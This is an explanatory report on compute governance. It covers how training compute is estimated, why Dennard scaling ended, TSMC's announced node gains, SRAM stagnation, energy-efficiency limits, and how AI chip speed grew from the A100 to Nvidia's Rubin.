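# Physical limits of chip scaling and what they imply for compute governance timelines

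## What is compute governance, and why does chip progress matter to it?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and computing power ("compute") that AI systems need. Governments already do this when they subsidise chip factories, pay for national computing centres, restrict sales of advanced chips to rival countries, and attach legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the general case for the approach.

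Compute governance rules use technical quantities, such as operations per training run or performance per chip, so what they cover changes as chips improve. A rule that covers a handful of companies one year may cover dozens a few years later. How fast that happens depends on the nature of AI chips and how their speed affects model training.

### The parts of an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks run on. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The H100 is sold as a package that holds several pieces of silicon, the largest of which, the logic die, does the calculating. According to Nvidia (2022), this die measures 814 square millimetres and carries 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up digital circuits. Some of those transistors form Tensor Cores, units that multiply matrices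 and add up the results.

Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the die and together hold 80 gigabytes of the data it is working on. According to Nvidia's current specification sheet, data moves between memory and die at 3.35 terabytes per second, and the chip draws up to 700 watts. Very dense wiring inside the package makes that data rate possible. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of the world's advanced logic dies and also does most of this packaging, under the name CoWoS, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. According to *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, demand has strained the supply of logic, packaging and memory since 2023.

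Manufacturers sort logic dies by process node, a generation of chipmaking technology named in nanometres. TSMC made the H100 on a node called 4N and its predecessor, the A100, on a 7-nanometre node. The number once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip. It no longer matches any measurement of the chip, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it performs each second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format that allows fractions. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵, or a million billion, per second. A regulator who copies a number off a specification sheet can easily be wrong by a factor of two or four. Nvidia's sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but that rate assumes "sparsity",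 meaning that half of a model's numbers are zero and the hardware skips them. Without sparsity, the rate is about 990 trillion. The chip also performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, without sparsity, by that of the H100. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is roughly 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on rated specifications, so the chips' relative performance on real workloads can differ.

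### From chips to training compute

AI developers use chips for training and inference. In training, the chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until it performs well. In inference, the finished model answers requests. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but a popular model gives billions of answers. Sastry and colleagues therefore judged that most AI compute went to inference, and cited an estimate of 90 per cent for Amazon's cloud business. The balance looks different for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and development. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that most of the research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule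 about final training runs therefore covers only part of a developer's chip use.

For a single run, the total number of operations is its training compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the formula that regulators can most easily apply from outside:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training**

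Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 per cent.

A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s, a cluster size that Elon Musk's xAI was the first to reach, in July 2024, would use roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the cluster has a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for about 7.8 million seconds. The total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation and about 4.7 × 10²⁶ at 60 per cent, so an outsider who knows the cluster and the dates but not the utilisation can still estimate the run's compute to within a factor of three.

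Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that training would take 67 days on Meta's cluster and 11 days on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The larger cluster would take less than three days to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models. Owning 100,000 H100s is no longer remarkable. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million in December 2025.

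A developer can check the result another way, because training compute roughly equals six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

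Chips matter so much to compute governance because two of the formula's four terms, utilisation and run length, have little room to grow. Utilisation cannot pass 100 per cent and rarely passes 60. State-of-the-art runs last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues report a general belief that none will ever take longer than a year. Large increases in training compute must therefore come from faster chips or more of them. The number format also matters. A developer who moves the example run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, with utilisation unchanged, performs 6 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days on the same chips.

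### Why compute looks governable

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could in principle regulate any of these. Sastry and colleagues single out compute partly because models have improved predictably as developers trained them with more of it, a pattern known as scaling laws. But their main argument is practical and rests on four properties: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and very few firms produce the hardware.

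Large clusters are detectable because of their size. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 100,000-chip cluster needs close to 130 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Buildings on that scale cover several football fields and need permits and grid connections. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. By September 2026, the explorer on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, even though Epoch AI has no powers of inspection. This is good evidence that outsiders can find large clusters, but much weaker evidence that they could find all of them, particularly if an owner hid one underground or inside another industrial plant, which Sastry and colleagues concede is possible. Finding a building also does not reveal what its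 chips are doing.

Compute is excludable because chips are physical. Whoever holds a chip can deny others access by disconnecting it, and two users cannot occupy it at the same time. Neither is true of a published algorithm, which anyone can easily copy. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Buyers have still found ways around export controls on chips by smuggling them, buying ones that fall just outside the rules, and renting controlled ones from cloud companies abroad.

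An inspector can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but has no similar way to measure talent. However, regulators care about what a model can do, and training compute is only a proxy for that. Erben and colleagues consider it the best proxy available before a model is released, but a weakening one, because developers now also improve models by letting them reason for longer at inference and by training them on the output of other models.

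The concentration of supply is the most striking of the four. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on a die and which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated since Sastry and colleagues wrote. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

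Sastry and colleagues argue that compute governance works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. All three conditions are eroding. Each year, better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. Hardware is also getting cheaper. By the paper's figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, which would cut the cost of a fixed training run to a quarter in four to five years. (They put the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP at no less than $100 million in cloud fees in early 2024, though the prices and utilisation they assume imply a little over $500 million.) And if developers learn to spread one training run efficiently over many small sites, they will no longer need a large data centre.

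One reply is that this erosion applies to a fixed level of capability, not to the frontier. Matching a 2023 model takes less compute every year, but building the best model of the day takes more, so the most capable systems should stay with a few large, visible developers. This holds as long as more compute keeps producing better models. It doesn't resolve the concern about a particular dangerous ability, though, because the compute needed to reach that ability still falls each year, whoever leads at the frontier.

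Some dangerous uses of AI may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. Researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and $200. Sastry and colleagues say other policies must deal with such cases.

They also worry that compute governance could be too effective. Reports on who computes what can expose private information and trade secrets, and authority over such an important resource concentrates power in whoever holds it. They would exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing. This gives up less oversight than it may seem, because they estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They would also have regulators review every threshold and list of controlled chips at least once a year.

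### Three instruments and the numbers inside them

Three instruments of compute governance depend most directly on the pace of chip progress. A compute threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. An export control bans the sale of chips above a certain performance to certain countries, and the United States scores chips by their total processing performance. Verification covers the ways a regulator or treaty partner could confirm how others are using their chips. Many of these, such as tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chip, are still at the research stage.

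Thresholds and export controls each rely on a numerical limit, while verification equipment would take years to design and install. The pace of chip progress determines how quickly those limits go out of date and whether the delay in verification is acceptable. How long would each instrument remain effective if chips kept improving quickly, and how long if physics, memory, packaging or money slowed them down?

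Of the three quantities needed for an answer, performance per chip is the one that export controls address directly. It also determines how many chips a regulated training run needs. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s operating for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. With chips ten times as fast, it would take about 320, which are much easier to buy, house or conceal.

The number of chips made per year determines how many buyers can assemble such a cluster, and it can change separately from chip performance. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled. Most of the increase came from making more chips, and the rest from a shift towards more powerful ones.

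Growth of the installed stock (all existing AI chips, weighted by performance) matters most for verification. According to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the stock has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old supply about 70 per cent of the stock, so a safeguard built into every new chip would cover most of the world's AI compute within a year of its introduction. If the stock grew 30 per cent a year, the share would be only 23 per cent, and older chips without the safeguard would make up most of the stock for more than two years unless their owners retired them early.

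## Why did smaller transistors stop meaning faster chips, and how much shrinking is left?

Until about 2005, a manufacturer that shrank its transistors could fit more of them on a die and run them faster without making the die much harder to cool. Since then, shrinking has added more transistors but little speed, and the newest process nodes add far fewer transistors than earlier ones did. Any rule based on what one chip can do depends on how much further transistors can shrink.

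### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but not how fast they run or how hot they get. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years.

Dennard scaling kept heat manageable as chips gained transistors. Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM worked it out in a 1974 paper, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that without it, transistor counts could not have kept doubling for decades, because the chips would eventually have produced more heat than anyone could remove.

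The derivation starts from the power that a transistor uses when it switches on and off:

**P = C × V² × f**

Here C is the capacitance (the charge the transistor needs per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the frequency (switches per second). Suppose an engineer divides the supply voltage and every length in the transistor by k.

- Capacitance is proportional to the area of the gate, the part that turns the transistor on, divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so C falls by k.
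- The current through the transistor also falls by k. Switching time is charge divided by current, or CV/I, so it falls by k as well and the frequency can rise by k.
- The power of one transistor becomes (C/k) × (V/k)² × (kf), which is P/k².
- Each transistor now takes up 1/k² of its old area, so k² of them fit where one did before. Power per unit area stays the same.

Each generation of chipmaking typically shrank transistor dimensions by a factor k of about 1.4. Taylor (2012), in *Is Dark Silicon Useful?*, calculates that twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, give 2.8 times the computing from the same area and power.

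Real chips followed the rule only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that the industry kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre. Designers also split the work into shorter steps, which let them double the frequency each generation, more than the transistors alone allowed. Power density rose 30-fold as a result, so chips were already running hot when the voltage stopped falling.

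### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should carry no current, but some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get across. This leakage falls exponentially as the threshold rises. At room temperature, cutting leakage by a factor of ten takes at least 60 millivolts of threshold (60 mV per decade). This limit comes from (kT/q) × ln 10, where k here is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. None of these depends on the size of the transistor. At 100°C, near the top of a chip's operating range, the limit rises to about 74 millivolts.

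Dennard scaling requires the threshold voltage to fall along with the supply voltage. Lowering the threshold from 300 to 214 millivolts, which is one scaling step (a division by 1.4), multiplies leakage per transistor by about 27, and the same area now holds twice as many transistors. Manufacturers could tolerate this while leakage was a negligible part of total power, but by the early 2000s it no longer was. Lowering only the supply voltage makes the transistor switch more slowly. Horowitz and colleagues report that from the 130-nanometre node onwards the supply voltage fell slowly, if at all.

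*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a rule of thumb that puts the voltage at about 1.3 volts at that node, compared with roughly 0.7 volts today. (CMOS is the type of circuit that nearly all digital chips use.) The theoretical minimum for a working switch is 36 millivolts, but a transistor at that voltage carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. The paper cites 0.5 volts as one estimate of the practical minimum. If that is the limit, lowering the voltage further can only roughly halve the energy of each switch, because energy depends on the square of the voltage.

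Leakage proved easier to reduce than engineers had feared. In the 2010s manufacturers replaced flat transistors with finFETs, in which the gate covers three sides of an upright fin and controls the current much better. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older type, the number on an H100, would leak about 520 watts, while the same number of finFETs with the lowest leakage reported would leak about 0.01 watts. But a better gate only brings a transistor closer to the limit of 60 mV per decade, so Taylor counts finFETs among the one-time improvements that cannot bring back a steady fall in voltage.

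### Dark silicon

If shrinking continues at a fixed voltage, the same formula gives a very different result.

| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × k² | × k² |
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ k | ÷ k |
| Supply voltage | ÷ k | unchanged |
| Frequency | × k | × k |
| Power per transistor | ÷ k² | unchanged |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | × k² |

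With a scaling factor k of 1.4, power density doubles every generation and is 32 times as high after five. No cooling system can keep up. Even if designers hold the frequency constant, power density rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation. The share of a chip that can run at full speed therefore shrinks each generation. Engineers call the part that must stay off or run slowly "dark silicon".

In Taylor's example, a chip moves from the 65- to the 32-nanometre node, which halves every length. The old chip has four cores (independent processing units) at 1.8 gigahertz. The new one has room for 16, and under Dennard scaling all of them would run at 3.6 gigahertz, giving eight times the computing. At a fixed voltage and the same total power, the designer can run four cores at 3.6 gigahertz, eight at 1.8 or all 16 at 0.9. Each option gives only twice the old chip's computing.

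*Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) combined projections for future transistors with measurements of more than 150 processors. It forecast that 21 per cent of a fixed-size chip would have to be switched off at 22 nanometres, and more than half at 8 nanometres. It also forecast that typical parallel programs would run at most 7.9 times as fast after five generations, compared with 32 times if performance had doubled each generation.

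*Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* accepts the power limit but disputes that designers must switch cores off. It argues that earlier studies considered only designs that lower voltage and frequency together, and that designers can keep every core working if they keep lowering the frequency after the voltage reaches its minimum. AI chips have developed in roughly this way. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, about the speed of the cores in Taylor's 65-nanometre example, and gets its performance by doing hundreds of thousands of operations per cycle.

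Running many units slowly works because circuits use more energy per operation when they run faster. In a calculation by Horowitz and colleagues for a simple 90-nanometre circuit, a small gain in performance takes about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Using many slow units only helps when a program divides into many parts that can run at once. Most programs do not, but the matrix arithmetic of neural networks does. Beyond a certain point, slowing the circuits further saves little energy relative to the speed lost. Circuits that operate below the threshold voltage use half as much energy per operation as efficient ones just above it, but run 100 to 1,000 times slower.

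Specialised circuits are the other way to work within a fixed power budget. Taylor estimated that building hardware for a single task cuts energy use by a factor of 10 to 1,000. So the loss of Dennard scaling hurt AI chips less than general-purpose processors, and the 2011 forecasts are a poor guide to AI performance. The loss still meant that further gains had to come from adding transistors and using them better.

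### What the newest nodes add

Each new generation also now adds fewer extra transistors than the last, which is hard to see from the node names. At the "3-nanometre" node, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart. The average transistor on an H100 takes up a square about 100 nanometres across. TSMC's next nodes, such as A16 and A14, are named in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre.

TSMC's announced gains are more informative. The figures for the 2-nanometre node (N2) come from TSMC's *Logic* research page, and the rest from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). A designer can have either the extra speed at the same power or the power saving at the same speed.

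| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Extra speed | Or power saving | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 3-nanometre node | 15% | 30% | more than 1.15× |
| A16 | 2027 | N2P, a faster N2 | 8–10% | 15–20% | 1.07–1.10× |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 10–15% | 25–30% | 1.2× |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | not given | not given | 1.06× |

Density here mostly means "chip density", TSMC's measure for a typical mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits. Logic density alone increases slightly more, by 1.23 times for A14. From N2 in 2025 to A13 in 2029, it rises by about 1.3 times. Doubling every two years would quadruple it over that period, but at TSMC's announced pace, doubling takes about ten years.

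Most of N2's improvement comes from a new gate-all-around transistor, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024). Current flows through a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. This cuts leakage further than a fin can, but the 60-millivolt limit still applies. Designers can also adjust the width of the sheets to trade speed against power.

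Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the back of the die from the front, where they compete with the signal wires for space. A16 is essentially N2P with this one change, and the table shows that it is up to 10 per cent faster or uses up to 20 per cent less power, and is 7 to 10 per cent denser. Manufacturers can make this change only once. TSMC offers backside power delivery on the nodes meant for AI and other data-centre chips, where it plans a new generation only every two years.

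Power use per transistor is now falling faster than density is rising. At the same speed, an A14 chip with 20 per cent more transistors than an N2 chip, each using 25 to 30 per cent less power, gives off 10 to 16 per cent less heat per unit area. So the dark-silicon problem has stopped getting worse at these nodes, mainly because density rises so slowly. These are TSMC's best-case figures, and the company has an incentive to overstate its progress, which makes it more credible that the density gains are small.

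Slow density growth also makes it harder to reduce the cost of each transistor, which is the economic half of Moore's law. A transistor gets cheaper only if density rises faster than the cost of processing a wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut dies. If density and wafer cost both rise by 15 per cent, each transistor costs the same as before. LaPedus notes in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that gate-all-around transistors are harder and more expensive to make than finFETs, and the cost of factories and their machines is rising as well. Buyers of AI chips can still benefit from a node that doesn't make transistors cheaper, because they save on electricity.

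### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

The memory on the logic die has scaled worst. Processors use SRAM (static random-access memory) to hold the data they need immediately. SRAM is fast but usually takes six transistors per bit. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell measured 0.021 square micrometres at the 5-nanometre node. WikiChip's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell was the same size on N3E, the main version of the 3-nanometre node. Logic density meanwhile improved by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, according to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*.

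Memory scaling partly recovered at the 2-nanometre node. TSMC's *Memory* research page gives a density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 1.1 times that of the previous node. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reports the same density for Intel's 18A process, an improvement of up to 23 per cent for Intel. But the memory cell still measures 0.021 square micrometres in both processes. If cells covered the whole area, a square millimetre would hold about 48 megabits, so they already fill roughly four-fifths of it. TSMC got its gain by fitting the circuits around the cells into less space, which can increase density by at most another 25 per cent or so.

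AI chips need more memory close to their arithmetic units than SRAM of this kind can provide. Storing the H100's 80 gigabytes at 38.1 megabits per square millimetre would take about 16,800 square millimetres of silicon, more than 20 times the area of the H100's die. Nearly all of a large model therefore has to sit in separate memory chips, and the speed of the connection to them also limits performance.

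### How far away are the physical limits?

One way to estimate how much shrinking is left is to extend past trends until they reach a physical limit. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu did this for graphics processors (GPUs), the family that includes the H100, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). Across 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that the number of cores and the process size explained 95 per cent of the variation in performance. Process size had halved about every 4.8 years, and the number of cores had doubled every 2.7 years. In their projection, process size shrinks until it reaches a limit, most likely between 0.7 nanometres (little more than a silicon atom) and 3 nanometres. After that, performance can grow only by making cores out of fewer transistors, until that reaches a limit too.

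Their median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. They expected the performance of the best GPUs to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected transistors to keep shrinking at their old pace and then stop around 2030. In 2026, node names still roughly fit that trend. TSMC went from 3 to 2 nanometres in about three years and plans to reach 1.4 in another three, which means a halving every five to six years. But node names no longer track transistor size, which the model relies on. If the names were real lengths, going from 3 to 1.4 nanometres would raise density 4.6 times, whereas TSMC's announced gains come to about 1.4 times. Actual shrinking had slowed sharply by 2026, and it may continue slowly past 2030.

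The model's measure of performance has also become less useful for AI, because it covers 32-bit arithmetic outside the Tensor Cores, whereas AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic inside them. The H100 reached 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic in 2022, and Google's TPUv7, on sale in 2026, performs about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. These figures don't refute the forecast, since they are for different operations, but a regulator who read the forecast as a ceiling on AI chips would be badly wrong. The forecast also leaves out stacked chips, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

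Ho and colleagues start from energy instead of size. They ask how many operations a CMOS chip could ever perform per joule, and add up two costs:

**energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × V²)**

The first part is the energy needed to switch transistors, and the second is the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They set a range for each quantity. For example, an operation on 4-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and the supply voltage could end up between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what the H100 achieves.

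One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. At the central estimate, a cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would draw less than one megawatt, compared with about 130 today. A government could then no longer find it by looking for large grid connections.

Much of that gain depends on improvements that nobody has scheduled. Ho and colleagues took the pessimistic end of their wire estimates from a 2022 industry roadmap, in which the spacing between gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, the voltage is 0.6 volts and capacitance doesn't change. Those values would cut the energy of each wire by a factor of only about 1.7 from today's level. The roadmap is probably too pessimistic, since TSMC's figures imply that power at a given speed will halve between the 3-nanometre node and A14 in 2028. Better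 design could provide some of the rest, since by the paper's rough count the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as the multiplication itself requires.

If GPU efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the pace that Ho and colleagues report, the 200-fold gain would take about 21 years. If efficiency improved only through new nodes, at A14's rate of up to 1.43 times in three years, the gain would take about 45 years. Either way, the limit is too distant to slow chips down during the next several revisions of a threshold or an export rule, so the pace of improvement is what matters over that period.

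Energy efficiency also has a more fundamental limit than that of CMOS. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the paper's figure of 10¹³ for current chips, and about seven above the H100's 2.8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule.

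Ordinary chips are unlikely to get that far. Ho and colleagues judge that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the energy of Landauer's minimum, and real multipliers also erase many intermediate results. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit, but it would need completely redesigned circuits.

Forethought also estimates that AI has 23 orders of magnitude of total headroom, with six from chip technology, five from making more chips and powering them with solar energy on Earth, and twelve from better software. Capturing the sun's whole output would raise the total to 32. Forethought presents these figures as rough. Its estimate for the current type of chip, about two orders of magnitude, is the 200-fold result from Ho and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm that result. A rule that counts operations would miss the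 software gains.

### The case that density has longer to run

People have been predicting the end of Moore's law for more than twenty years, and engineers have repeatedly found ways around the obstacles. Some known options are still unused. TSMC plans to reach 2029 without High-NA EUV, the newest and most expensive type of lithography machine. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told Tom's Hardware that the company may have to adopt it one day. Intel intends to start using it in 2027 or 2028.

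Transistors can also still get smaller. Ho and colleagues estimate that the minimum width of a transistor is between 2.5 and 15 nanometres. If manufacturers could reduce the spacing between gates from 48 nanometres to 15, and shrink the other dimension in proportion, density would rise about tenfold. According to a 2021 analysis that Epoch AI cites, density gains of 20 to 100 times are achievable, depending on how well manufacturers learn to stack layers of circuits.

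Stacking could keep transistor counts rising long after transistors stop shrinking, but it does not reduce the energy each operation uses. The H100 already draws up to 700 watts for a die of about eight square centimetres. A stack of ten such dies would have to lose ten times as much heat through the same surface, so most of it would have to stay switched off or run very slowly unless each operation used far less energy. Memory suits stacking better than logic does because only a small part of it is active at any moment. Extra layers of memory would also make up for SRAM cells that no longer shrink.

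## How have AI chips kept improving since?

The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for Rubin, its 2026 chip, or 160 times as many. Smaller transistors account for a small part of that gain. The rest comes from using numbers with fewer bits, putting more silicon and power in each package, and counting operations more generously. Some of these sources can keep providing gains for years, while others are nearly used up.

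### From the A100 to Rubin

The table below gives each chip's dense speed (its speed without sparsity) in trillions of operations per second. The figures come from Nvidia's A100 datasheet, comparison of later chips and Rubin specifications. Nvidia (2025) lists most speeds for the B200 and B300, both Blackwell chips, with sparsity, so the table halves those figures. Rubin's maximum power comes from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026).

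| Chip | Process | Large dies | Transistors | Maximum power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | N7 | 1 | 54 billion | 400 W | 312 | 624 (integers only) | – |
| H100 (2022) | 4N | 1 | 80 billion | 700 W | 990 | 1,979 | – |
| B200 (2024) | 4NP | 2 | 208 billion | 1,200 W | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| B300 (2025) | 4NP | 2 | 208 billion | 1,400 W | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
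| Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | 2 | 336 billion | 2,300 W | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

The next table splits the gains into factors. The first four multiply to give the gain in 16-bit speed. The fourth is the part of that gain the first three don't explain, and it mainly reflects how much of the die Nvidia devotes to 16-bit matrix units.

| Source of gain | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin | A100 to Rubin |
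|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transistors per unit area | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Clock speed | 1.3 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 16-bit operations per transistor per cycle | 1.65 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| **16-bit speed** | **3.2** | **2.5** | **1.6** | **12.8** |
| Narrower number formats | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 8.75 |
| **Speed in the fastest format** | **6.3** | **5.1** | **3.5** | **112** |
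| Power (not a factor in the speed) | 1.75 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 5.75 |

Rubin is about 13 times as fast as the A100 when both use the same number format. Narrower formats raise the ratio to 112, and a new form of sparsity raises it to the advertised 160.

Dedicated matrix units were once a major source of gains. Nvidia introduced them as Tensor Cores in its Volta generation, which followed the P100 chip of 2016. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calculates that the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. That gain includes the one-time addition of Tensor Cores. Nvidia also doubled the matrix throughput of each core between the A100 and the H100. Since the H100, 16-bit speed has only kept pace with the number of transistors. The B200 has 2.6 times the transistors and 2.5 times the speed of the H100, and Rubin has 1.6 times the transistors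 and 1.6 times the speed of the B200.

The gain per unit of energy is smaller still. At full power, Rubin performs 1.7 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 0.8 trillion for the A100. That is a 2.2-fold improvement in six years, or about 14 per cent a year. Rubin is less efficient by this measure than the B200, which performs 2.1 trillion. Operators can limit Rubin to 1,800 watts, the setting that Nvidia considers most efficient, according to Chu and colleagues. Even if the chip lost no speed at that setting, the improvement over the A100 would be less than threefold. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin at full power performs 4.9 times as many operations per joule as the A100.

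Sparsity deserves little weight. On chips up to Blackwell, developers had to force numbers to zero to benefit from it. This made models less accurate, and Chu and colleagues report that programmers basically ignored the feature. Rubin instead detects zeros that occur anyway and skips them, so it reaches 50,000 trillion operations per second only on data with enough zeros. Many engineers doubt this will work well either.

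Nvidia's claims about whole workloads are harder to judge. Nvidia projected that its Blackwell racks would answer requests 30 times as fast per chip as H100s, although a B200 performs only five times as many operations per second, even with 4-bit numbers against the H100's 8-bit ones. The test required a new token every 50 milliseconds from a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. A model that large has to run on many chips at once, which favours the system with better connections between them. For training, Nvidia projected a fourfold gain. A rule that counts operations should use the dense figures, but a regulator who used them alone to estimate how many users a cluster can serve would underestimate Blackwell.

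### How short can numbers get?

Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers and take up less memory and wiring. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, and then to 8 or 4.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so 4-bit formats need scaling factors to represent a model's parameters. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, divides a model's numbers into blocks of 16, and the chip multiplies every number in a block by that block's 8-bit scaling factor. A second factor applies to the whole table of numbers. The block factors add half a bit per number, so each number takes up about 4.5 bits. Nvidia reports that when a trained model answers requests using NVFP4, its accuracy is often within about 1 per cent of its accuracy with 8-bit numbers.

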